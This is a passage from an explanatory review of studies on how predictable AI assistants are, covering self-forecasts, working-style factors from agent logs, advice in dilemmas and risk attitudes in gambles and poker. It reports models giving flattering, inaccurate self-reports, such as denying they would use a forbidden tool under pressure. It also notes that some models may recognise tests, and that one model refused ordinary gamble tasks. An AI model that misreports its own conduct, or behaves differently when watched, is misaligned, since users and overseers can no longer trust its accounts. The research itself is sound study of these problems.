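Self-knowledge can improve a forecast only where models behave differently from one another. If every model finds law harder than geography, then a model that predicts this about itself will seem to know itself, but so will one that knows only what AI is generally like. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

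model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If c is .90, the share is about 4% when r is .88 and 75% when r is .45.

The share was about 4% for answering exam questions correctly, because the models did badly on much the same subjects, and about 97% for an airline customer-service test that recorded how often an agent broke company policy. Failing to beat the general forecast on the exam is hardly evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, because it had almost no chance to show any. The same failure on the airline test is stronger evidence. On that test, the models' forecasts about themselves correlated at only .11 with their behaviour, even after they had seen how each case began.

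The airline result also has weaknesses. Each model had only seven conditions to rank, and a model can't tell from the opening of a long conversation how hard the customer will push later. A test of discrimination is probably better evidence. It had 33 conditions and a model-specific share of about 76%, and the models could see its questions about loans, jobs or parole in full. The models' forecasts about themselves and about AI agents in general both scored .26.

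Models may have a little self-knowledge. A model's forecasts from the exact questions still added a little, with a correlation of .12, after the researchers allowed for what the other models' behaviour already predicted. Some of that could come from reading the questions well, which would help a model predict any AI.

### A flattering answer

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favourable estimates than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations in which a high rate means harmful behaviour, they estimated their own rate 15 percentage points lower. For exam results, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own 7 points higher. The largest error came from a test of whether an agent under growing pressure will use a forbidden tool. Every model flatly denied that it would, whatever the situation, and these estimates were on average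 42 points below the models' actual rates.

An assistant's promise that it would never do something is weak evidence that it won't. Where nobody can test the behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking the assistant about AI agents in general rather than about itself, which gives an equally accurate but less flattering forecast, or using measurements of a similar model.

Stronger models did not clearly make better forecasts. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the leading models' forecasts from a description were .02 better than the smaller models', with an uncertainty range from .12 worse to .17 better, so a modest improvement is possible. In some tests, the leading models misbehaved too rarely for there to be a pattern to predict, perhaps because they recognised that they were being tested.

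The researchers also tried to teach self-knowledge by training four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of question.

### Regular habits, wrongly described

A model that describes its own behaviour inaccurately may still behave consistently. Suppose the coding agent says it always checks before deleting files, but it never checks in "temp" folders. Its answer is wrong, yet its behaviour follows a simple rule that a developer could learn.

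In Contreras's study, people rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, and their ratings agreed well with those of the judging models (.63). The models evidently differed in how guarded they were, and observers could see it. But the models' own reports of guardedness correlated with people's ratings at −.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' behaviour predicted a model's own at .53, so behaviour did not vary at random. But AI assistants largely share that regularity, so it doesn't show that each model has a steady character of its own.

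Steady answers don't prove steady behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated their questions, the models' forecasts were highly reproducible (reliabilities of .8 to .95) but predicted almost nothing. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts they recorded are in questionnaire answers, so these shifts can't establish how much the models' behaviour would vary.

The results rule out reading a model's character from a questionnaire with few reversed items, or accepting its own account without checking it against behaviour. They leave open whether a model has lasting traits. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that it has none, and point to methods that look for patterns across large numbers of responses. For instance, in *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models judge more than 100,000 words. They separated what all the models agreed on from each model's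 general lean towards one end of the scale, and treated each model's distinctive reactions to particular words as its fingerprint.

Such a fingerprint can identify a model, but a user can't tell from it whether the model will ask before deleting a file. To find that out, someone has to record what the agent does when it has files to delete. A single trial in a "temp" folder would reveal the exception that the agent leaves out when it describes its own behavior, but only if the tester thought to run one.

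## Working style, measured from what agents do

Researchers and developers already record much of what agents do, though rarely to study their habits. When they test an agent on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of scored tasks, they often publish the full log of each run. The log contains the agent's messages, its commands, their results and sometimes its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 logs from 21 benchmarks and searched them for habits that come from the model, not from the task or the harness.

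The researchers analysed only 27,803 of these runs. They excluded about 63,000 from models outside the study, mostly ones trained further for a particular task, and about as many that were too short or recorded only a result. They also dropped models that had done only one kind of task. They then kept at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness, so that heavily tested models would not dominate the sample. This left 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, research and customer dialogue.

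### From a log to numbers

The researchers used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to classify what the agent was doing in each of the 947,383 steps in these runs, using ten categories such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting. They then calculated 211 features for each run from these labels. Some features measure how often a category occurs, while others measure when it occurs in the run, which categories occur in the same step, or which category follows another. For example, one feature is the probability that an agent plans in the step after it has evaluated a result.

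Another 107 features describe how the agent writes. For these, the researchers removed code, file paths and web links from the text and ran a word-counting program, LIWC-22, on the rest. The program calculates, for instance, what percentage of the words are "we" or express politeness.

The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects. The equation they used to estimate those effects also needs a term for the model, although they don't subtract it. Without that term, if nine in ten runs in one harness used the same wordy model, the estimated harness effect would include the model's wordiness. Subtracting that effect would then remove the habit the researchers were looking for.

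### Three tests for a habit

Each feature had to pass tests of stability, consistency and discriminability. For stability, the researchers took each pairing of a model and a task, split its runs at random into two halves and averaged the feature in each half. If r is the correlation between the two sets of averages, the reliability of all the runs together is

2r / (1 + r),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula for k = 2. Averaged over ten random splits, it had to reach 0.7, a conventional minimum in psychological testing.

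An agent can pass this test even if its behaviour isn't stable from one run to the next. The coin-flipping assistant would pass if other models were cautious at different rates, because its average over many runs barely changes even though each run is random.

To test consistency, the researchers correlated the models' averages on one type of task with their averages on another, then averaged these correlations over all pairs of types with at least four models in common. They required a result of at least 0.3 because research on people rarely finds higher correlations between situations. This is a modest requirement, since a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

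Discriminability is the share of the remaining variation that lies between models:

variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model).

This share had to be at least 0.10.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability test, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 of those also distinguished between models. These 79 include 45% of the writing features but only 15% of the action features. Models may therefore differ more reliably in how they write than in how they work. But 100 of the action features measure how often one category follows another, and some of these sequences may be too rare to measure well.

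### Six factors

Many of the 79 features are correlated, so Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few underlying dimensions. Two factors account for 78% of the differences between models in the action features, and four account for 71% in the writing features.

| Factor | What an agent with a high score does | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
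| Planful | Says what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B, MiniMax M2.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V2.5 | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
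| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with phrases such as "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B | Most other models are near the average |

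The factors measure less than their names suggest. A "responsible" agent words its messages politely, which gives a buyer no evidence of whether it will handle a database carefully. "Talkative" describes the form of an agent's sentences, so an agent can score high on it while writing very little.

"Planful" is the factor most relevant to the safety argument, because an agent that announces its next step gives the user a chance to stop it. But the planful and deliberate scores depend on how well GPT-OSS-120B labelled the steps. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, the two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The person found planning in 11 steps and reasoning in 8, while the model found planning in 22 and reasoning in 18. This is a very small check, and random labelling errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of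 steps, but systematic errors would not. For example, if the labelling model mistakes a phrase like "now I'll open the file" for a plan, an agent that talks this way will score as planful even if it plans very little.

Missing text could also distort the scores. The researchers counted an agent's reasoning where the logs contained it, but OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of its commercial models, and 15 of the 18 OpenAI models scored below average on planfulness. But hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 1.10 standard deviations below the average model, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning anyone can read, scored 1.28 below.

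Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different task each time, to check that no single kind of task had produced the factors. Both action factors were almost unchanged in all twelve repeats. The absolutist factor changed a lot without the software engineering runs and disappeared without the dialogue runs.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are probably the same model, but the researchers don't discuss how they compare. One scores 2.38 on absolutism and the other −0.66, a gap of three standard deviations. On the other five factors, they differ by 0.3 to 0.7. If they are the same model, a buyer should ignore the absolutism scores and not read much into a gap of half a standard deviation on the other factors.

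### What a few runs reveal

A threshold of 0.10 for discriminability means that a feature can count as a trait when the model explains only a tenth of the variation between runs. The other nine tenths come from differences between individual jobs, from chance, and from whatever the adjustment for task and harness missed. One run therefore reveals very little about the model, but an average over many runs can reveal a lot. The share of variance is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same model, so it can serve as r in the Spearman–Brown formula. For ten runs, the reliability of the average is

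10 × 0.10 / (1 + 9 × 0.10) = 0.53,

and for thirty runs it is 0.77.

Many features are well above the threshold, so users can learn them from fewer runs.

| Feature | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature at the threshold | .10 | .25 | .53 | .77 |
| Share of planning in what the agent does | .24 | .49 | .76 | .90 |
| Use of the word "we" | .49 | .74 | .91 | .97 |

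Suppose Priya is choosing between two coding agents and wants the one that searches fewer files midway through a job, a feature close to the threshold. She gives each agent one job. If the feature follows a bell curve, there is only about a 60% chance that the agent that searches less in her trial also searches less in general. Her chance of picking correctly rises to 67% with three jobs each, 76% with ten, and 84% with thirty. She would do better to judge the agents on how much they plan, because one job each gives her a 66% chance of picking correctly.

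Someone who uses a coding agent all day may see thirty runs within a week and could learn even a weak trait before the next version arrives, but someone who books two trips a year with an assistant could not. Even knowing an agent's average exactly helps little in predicting how it will do the next job, because at the threshold of .10 the average correlates with a single new run at no more than .32, the square root of .10.

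These figures compare models, so they can make an assistant seem harder to learn than it is. If every model on the market ran the tests after 99% of its code changes, the feature would fail the discriminability test because the models would barely differ, but a user could predict the behavior almost perfectly. The method discards such shared habits, although they may be among the most useful things for a newcomer to know about AI agents.

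Some of the variation between a model's runs is systematic, because the model responds in its own way to particular kinds of job. Mischel and Shoda found the same sort of if-then pattern in children. If an agent's behaviour varies less on Priya's kind of work, she could learn its habits there faster than the table implies. But what she learned might not help her with other kinds of work.

### Style changes between versions

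Even thirty runs of one version are a poor guide to the next if it works differently, as several successors in the study did. GPT-5.1 was the least planful model, 2.65 standard deviations below average, while GPT-5.5 was 0.71 above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to average on planfulness (0.19) and often narrated its checking (1.18 on the energetic factor). Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most planful model in the study (1.98) and narrated much less than average (−0.79). Someone who had learned to follow Sonnet 4.5's work through remarks like "Great, I can see" would have had to learn to rely on Sonnet 4.6's stated plans instead.

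Working style can differ between versions of a model that share a name. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. The June version scored 0.97 on planfulness and 4.33 on polite wording, while the October version scored −0.96 and 1.67.

Across all the models, newer ones were more planful (r = .42) and less deliberate (−.24), talkative (−.36), responsible (−.68) and energetic (−.53). Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models for agent work, which rewards brief, planned execution over conversation. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A few early models with extremely high scores, such as the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, probably make the decline in polite wording look steeper than it was for most models.

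Planfulness was the only factor that correlated positively with task success (r = .38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly helps. The correlation can't establish this, because newer models both plan more and succeed more, and they may succeed for other reasons. Similarly, models with polite wording succeeded less often (r = −.31), but the politest models were old, which is a more plausible explanation than their politeness. To find out whether planning helps, researchers would have to make the same model plan more or less and compare the results.

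The factors barely correlated with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which fits the earlier failures of self-report. The average absolute correlation was .11, and the energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at .07. The extraversion mismatch is weak evidence against self-reports, since a model that accurately describes itself as extraverted might still not write "let me check" very often.

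### Benchmark runs and ordinary work

Few of the runs resemble ordinary use, although they came from real agents. Just over half came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work by typing commands. Only 180 runs had an agent operate the kind of graphical interface most people use. The study also excluded runs with fewer than five steps, so the results provide little evidence about quick questions.

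Benchmarks also lack some of the conditions that prompt an agent's habits. Most benchmarks have no one to answer questions, so an agent that would ask a real user before deleting files can't do so. Nobody loses work if it deletes the wrong files, and some models may recognise that they are being tested. The ten categories are also too broad to capture many of a user's concerns. For example, deleting a folder and backing it up both count as "executing".

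*AgentHabit* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. Its 23 scales describe habits that a user would notice, such as whether an agent asks clarifying questions or searches the web. It profiles 18 models on 86 everyday tasks that an agent can reasonably do in several ways. The models showed distinct tendencies here too. Instructions in the prompt easily changed some habits but hardly affected others. Training a model further on another model's runs changed only part of its profile. So a user who dislikes an agent's way of working can sometimes tell it to work differently, but has to find out which habits instructions can change.

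Commercial testers now measure style as well. *AI Model Evaluations*, a page where the testing firm Artificial Analysis describes its benchmarks, lists a new one called AA-PersonalityBench. It scores models on 30 personality traits, which it combines into 8 indexes, and on 21 characteristics of how they communicate, but not on whether their answers are correct. The test questions are private, so developers can't easily train a model to do well on them, but outsiders can't check them either. Such a test could help someone choose an assistant whose manner they like, but it would not measure what the assistant does with their files.

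### The advice that models give

Many users mainly ask an assistant for advice, and two assistants that write differently may still give the same advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this advice with a method they call STAR. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", into dilemmas that a user might bring to an assistant. Each dilemma offers two courses of action, one that shows a trait and another that shows its opposite. The traits were empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

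Ten people judged which action was preferable in each of 2,262 dilemmas. The researchers put the same dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each at temperature 1, and told them to commit to one option. The models answered in their own words, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 of these matches by hand, and all were correct.

On dilemmas where people split about evenly, a model still gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Taubenfeld and colleagues present this as a lack of diversity compared with people, but they asked one model twenty times and ten different people once each. One person asked the same question twenty times would probably repeat themselves too. The result is encouraging for learnability, because a user who knows which option a model favours in a dilemma can predict its recommendation at least nine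 times out of ten. This holds only if rewording the dilemma doesn't change the answer, and rerunning the same prompt doesn't test that.

It is fairer to compare ten people with ten models. The researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families and found that, even where people were evenly divided, on average at least 83% of the models recommended the same action. Because this measure counts whichever option is more popular, it would average 62% even if all ten models chose by tossing coins. The 83% is well above that, so the models share many of their leanings.

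Shared leanings make it easier to switch assistants, since much of what a user has learned about one will hold for the next. They also weaken the case for using several models to spread risk. A manager who asks three assistants whether to confront a colleague may mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, when all three share the same leaning on a question that divides people. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't argue that an assistant should copy the spread of human opinion, and they leave open what it should do when people disagree.

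When at least eight of the ten raters preferred the same action, even some leading models favoured the opposite 15 to 20% of the time, and smaller models did so much more often. In one dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is and wants to know whether to admit it. Nine out of ten raters preferred hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it because openness builds trust. The raters were mostly American and British, and a majority can be wrong, so advice that differs from theirs isn't necessarily bad. But a user who expects an assistant to give the advice most people would give will sometimes be wrong.

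The instruction to choose one option also matters, because without it a model may set out both sides and leave the decision to the user. In dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time, although all 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But these dilemmas measure advice rather than conduct, and a model that tells a user to act at once might still work slowly and carefully on its own tasks.

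## Risk appetite

Advice to act at once suggests a taste for risk, but what an assistant would give up to avoid uncertainty measures that taste more exactly. Suppose it can choose between a sure payment and a coin flip that pays either 20 tokens or nothing (tokens here are points in a game, not pieces of text). The flip's average payout, or *expected value*, is 10 tokens. If the assistant prefers a sure 12 to the flip but prefers the flip to a sure 6, some payment in between is worth exactly as much to it as the flip. Economists call that payment the *certainty equivalent*. An agent is *risk-neutral* if its certainty equivalent equals the expected value, *risk-averse* if it is lower, and *risk-seeking* if it is higher.

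Mikaelson and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used this gamble to test how steady models' attitudes to risk are. They offered it against every whole number of tokens from 5 to 15, fifty times each, and fitted the curve

P(sure | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))),

where x is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the x at which the model takes the sure amount half the time, or −β₀/β₁. For example, a model that always gambles against 7 tokens or fewer, always takes 9 or more, and is evenly split at 8 has a certainty equivalent of 8. The 2 tokens it gives up on average to avoid the flip are its *risk premium*.

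On this scale, a score of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. A model that maximises expected value prefers the gamble to a sure 9 and a sure 11 to the gamble, but a sure 10 ties with the gamble. If the model always takes the sure 10, its curve crosses the halfway mark between 9 and 10, which gives a score of 9.5. A slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2 would get the same score.

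### Steadiness under rewording

The researchers then changed details that should not affect a real preference. They swapped the order of the options, asked for the answer in other formats, and showed the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. They also tried 37 wordings, including legal jargon and detective fiction, and added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest gap between versions. For wording and added sentences, that gap excludes the most extreme fifth of versions.

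| Model | Reruns | Wording | Added sentence | Option order | Amounts together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower numbers mean steadier behaviour, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others. Some of its change in behaviour may be reasonable, because one added sentence tells the model that its tokens convert to compute credits, and elsewhere the researchers treat a link between tokens and computing power as a real change to the decision.

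Fifteen OpenAI models from five generations played the same game. The full-size models moved towards neutral, and their answers became steadier. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. Someone who had learned that GPT-4.1 would take a sure 8 over the flip would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-5.1. Smaller models approached neutral less directly. The smallest model's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutral.

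### Why newer models are steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the one with the higher value. The calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so a model can be perfectly consistent without having any lasting attitude to risk.

Older models could usually calculate the expected value of a gamble, but they were more likely than newer ones to give the story around it more weight than the numbers. The researchers had other AI models classify the written reasoning of an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Most models stated the expected value in at least 93% of the choices in which they went against it, and they rarely got it wrong. Among replies that followed expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's ignored the story, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. Older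 OpenAI models did come closer to neutral when they saw all the amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, which is consistent with difficulty calculating expected value, since both make the calculation easier.

The researchers conclude that newer models have become more willing to act on expected value, rather than newly able to calculate it. This is less clear for OpenAI's models, the only ones whose stability they tracked over several generations. The share of replies that stated an expected value rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6, so these models may also have become more likely to calculate it. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its choice.

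*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) independently supports this. It compared 20 models with an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. The choices of leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, correlated with this agent's at .86 or higher, compared with below .5 for leading conversational models. Reasoning models' choices also barely changed with the order of the options or with whether the prompt described gains or losses. The ordinary and mathematically trained versions of open models such as Qwen2.5-7B differed in the same way, so Ge and colleagues think mathematical training is a key cause.

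The study used only three pairs of gambles, a narrow basis, and one result suggests that tests stating exact odds make models look more risk-neutral than they are. When the models saw a list of past payoffs instead, they all moved away from maximising expected payoff, conversational models by far the most. In real decisions, a record of past outcomes is available more often than exact odds.

Other kinds of training may have the opposite effect. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse, and that this caution persists even when prompts discourage it.

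Models can also be steady without calculating expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared scenarios in which models were cautious. In three of them, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and rewording the scenario moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three others, a low result just meant less of something, such as revenue, and rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is steady when the situation points to a single rule, such as "maximise the average" or "never let the bridge close", and that without one it has to decide afresh each time what matters most.

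### Larger sums and other people's tokens

A model that is stable on a small gamble may behave differently on a large one. One experiment used coin flips with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times that value. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every size, but the four leading models grew more cautious as the sums rose. In place of a flip paying $5 million or $15 million, GPT-5.6 would accept a guaranteed payment of about $9.2 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 about $8.5 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 about $7.6 million. A fund manager who tested one of these four models with a small account would misjudge how it would handle a large one.

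The second five million dollars usually matters less to a person than the first, so this caution need not come from a dislike of uncertainty. Someone who owns nothing else and values every doubling of their money equally would settle for √(5 × 15), or about $8.7 million. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two motives.

The results for the smaller models also depend on the test. In another set of plain dollar gambles, Llama 4 Maverick valued a coin flip between $400 and nothing at only about $123. The prompt for the larger sums stated the expected value, which may explain why Llama looked risk-neutral in that test.

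The researchers then repeated the 20-token flip but varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person.

| Model | Its own tokens | A person's tokens | Another AI's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
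| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Users could learn a rule as short as "more careful with a person's tokens than with its own". Models also generally became more cautious when the tokens determined how much computing power an AI would get or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness, and when each token was worth $10 to a person. Of the 20 reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 never shifted. All the rewards were imaginary, so these results show how models respond to a description of stakes.

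### Decisions with a story attached

Thirteen more realistic scenarios involved matters such as crops, medical treatment and an AI's own resources. Their units and ranges differ, so the researchers placed each certainty equivalent (CE) on a common scale between the gamble's worst outcome L and its best outcome H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L).

A neutral model scores 0.5. The paper then estimates how each model would treat a plain gamble of the same size and spread, and attributes the difference to the story.

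The story made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. It affected GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro only when they invested a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios, most of all in one about its own autonomy. There, it chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions out of every 100 over an even chance of getting 80 or 10. It wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight catches its errors.

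Opus 5's low certainty equivalent is weak evidence of risk aversion. It indicates caution only if Opus 5 wants more of what is offered, and Opus 5 may prefer less autonomy. A choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 45 would separate the two explanations.

Mikaelson and colleagues combined these scenarios with eight versions of the token game into a risk profile for each model. A profile has three parts:

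- *Level* is the model's average position. Every model except Qwen3-8B was at least slightly risk-averse, and Opus 5 was much more so than the other leading models.
- *Domain sensitivity* records whether some situations make a generally cautious model risk-seeking, or the reverse. None did so for any model, though for several models few results were far enough from neutral to count.
- *Transition* is how abruptly the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually, which makes their choices near the switching point harder to predict.

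Stories influence newer models less than older ones. Across the seven families, they affected the older models in 65 of 131 usable conditions and the newer ones in 43 of 141. But not every model is moving towards simple arithmetic, since Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 react more to the size and spread of plain gambles than their predecessors did.

Claude Opus 5.5 has no profile because it refused too often. It refused every time the tokens were its own and 69% of the time when they were a person's, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. A refusal chooses neither the gamble nor the sure option, though the researchers describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may be poor evidence of how the model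 weighs risks.

### Drones, patients and poker

Gambles with stated odds are unlike most of the work people give to assistants. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks with hidden risks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among three investments. Participants also rated the danger from 0 to 100. This lets the researchers distinguish a model that overlooks a danger from one that sees it and accepts it. They sorted decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most risk-taking (5), and scored each participant by

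A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

where E(x) is the average decision at perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In both the medical and the investment task, the order from most cautious to most risk-taking was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the most risk-taking, and the other five kept their order. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across the three tasks (Kendall's W = 1.00), but only after excluding Grok 4. With all six models, their rankings give a W of .62, and the drone ranking correlates with each of the others at only .33.

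Grok 4, the one model that breaks the pattern, was careful with patients but much less careful as a drone pilot. Leaving it out makes risk attitudes look more general than they are. Still, the other five models kept the same order across these very different tasks, which is unlikely to be chance.

The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. The researchers suggest that training pushes models towards an average attitude. That may be true, but any six people would probably also cover a narrower range than a hundred.

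People may find these attitudes hard to recognise. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), a news article about a follow-up study by the same group, reports that experts ranked models by riskiness using unlabelled records of the models' decisions. The group found a "significant perceptual gap", and a colleague commented that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take. If so, people may not be able to learn an assistant's risk appetite just by watching its decisions, even when that appetite is steady.

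Poker lets researchers watch the same models take risks hundreds of times. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em in sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. They recorded how often each model entered a hand, meaning it chose to bet before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18 to 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions.

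Four models played much the same way against mixed opponents as they did alone. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, took more risks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, took fewer. A user who had seen the models play only alone would have ranked these two correctly but underestimated the gap between them.

When the researchers increased the compulsory bets from 10 chips to as many as 200, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fewer hands and raised less, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini barely changed. Rong and colleagues warn that a model may look stable because it doesn't respond to signals of risk that ought to matter. Poker play also reflects skill as well as risk appetite, since a good player changes strategy when the bets rise.

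### Separating risk from response bias

Any of these scores could partly reflect a habit of favouring one answer label or position. Meyer and colleagues found that this response bias accounts for most differences between models on personality questionnaires, and they measured an even larger average bias on risk instruments (0.51, compared with 0.30 for personality).

The best protection against a model's preference for one option letter is to put the gamble first in half the trials and second in the other half. If a preference for option B raises the model's certainty equivalent by half a token when the gamble is B and lowers it by half a token when the gamble is A, the average is unaffected. Mikaelson and colleagues balanced the order in this way. Varying the sure amount also helps, because a model that always picks the same letter never switches as the amount changes, and the researchers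 excluded results without a clear switch.

Comparing a model with itself further guards against position bias. If Opus 5 favours one position equally in two versions of the token game, that habit can't explain why it is more careful with a person's tokens than with its own. A constant position bias also can't explain why some models play poker more cautiously as the bets rise. It could explain some of the differences between models at poker, because the prompt always listed the actions as fold, call and raise, and models may favour different positions.

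In the study by Sun and colleagues, the medical scale always ran from 1, the most urgent and therefore most cautious level, to 5, and the safest investment was always listed first. A model that tends to pick low numbers and first items would look cautious in both tasks, which may explain Grok 4's results. This tendency explains less about the other five models, whose ranking stayed the same in the drone task, where scores were based on the path they flew.

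### When the predictable choice is wrong for the user

A model that always maximises expected monetary value is about as learnable as an assistant can be, because anyone with the relevant numbers can calculate its choice. But that choice may not suit the user. Suppose a family's $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, and insurance costs $450. The expected loss is $300, so the model would advise against insurance, however the family worded the question. Most families would pay the extra $150 to avoid the risk of losing $300,000.

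Today's models might well recommend the insurance, since even GPT-5.6 became cautious with the teachers' pensions. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only lotteries with even odds, so their results don't show how models treat rare disasters. They also caution that choices in lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it can take a dangerous shortcut.

Users who know that an assistant judges options by their average outcome can correct for it by stating which loss they can't accept. The scenarios with stated consequences suggest that this can work, since some models were both cautious and steady in them. But users have to know what to say, and if they don't, an assistant can't easily guess their attitude to risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that models made reasonable choices for a given kind of person in simple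 situations but did worse in more complex ones.

Opus 5 is more like an adviser who raises such concerns without being asked, as good judgement sometimes requires. In the pension scenario, it pointed out that the fund owes fixed payments and that retired teachers can't easily recover from a shortfall. But its judgement was hard to predict. When it was offered a choice between a sure return of 5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, it chose the sure return in one run and the gamble in another, with detailed reasons each time. A client who asked only once would have had no way of knowing that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

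## Refusal boundaries

An assistant's refusals can vary between runs, as Opus 5's pension advice did. *RAW* (2026), which analyses logs of real conversations, describes a user who sent an assistant the same yes-or-no question twice in one month. The assistant refused once and answered once, and the user continued only the conversation in which it answered.

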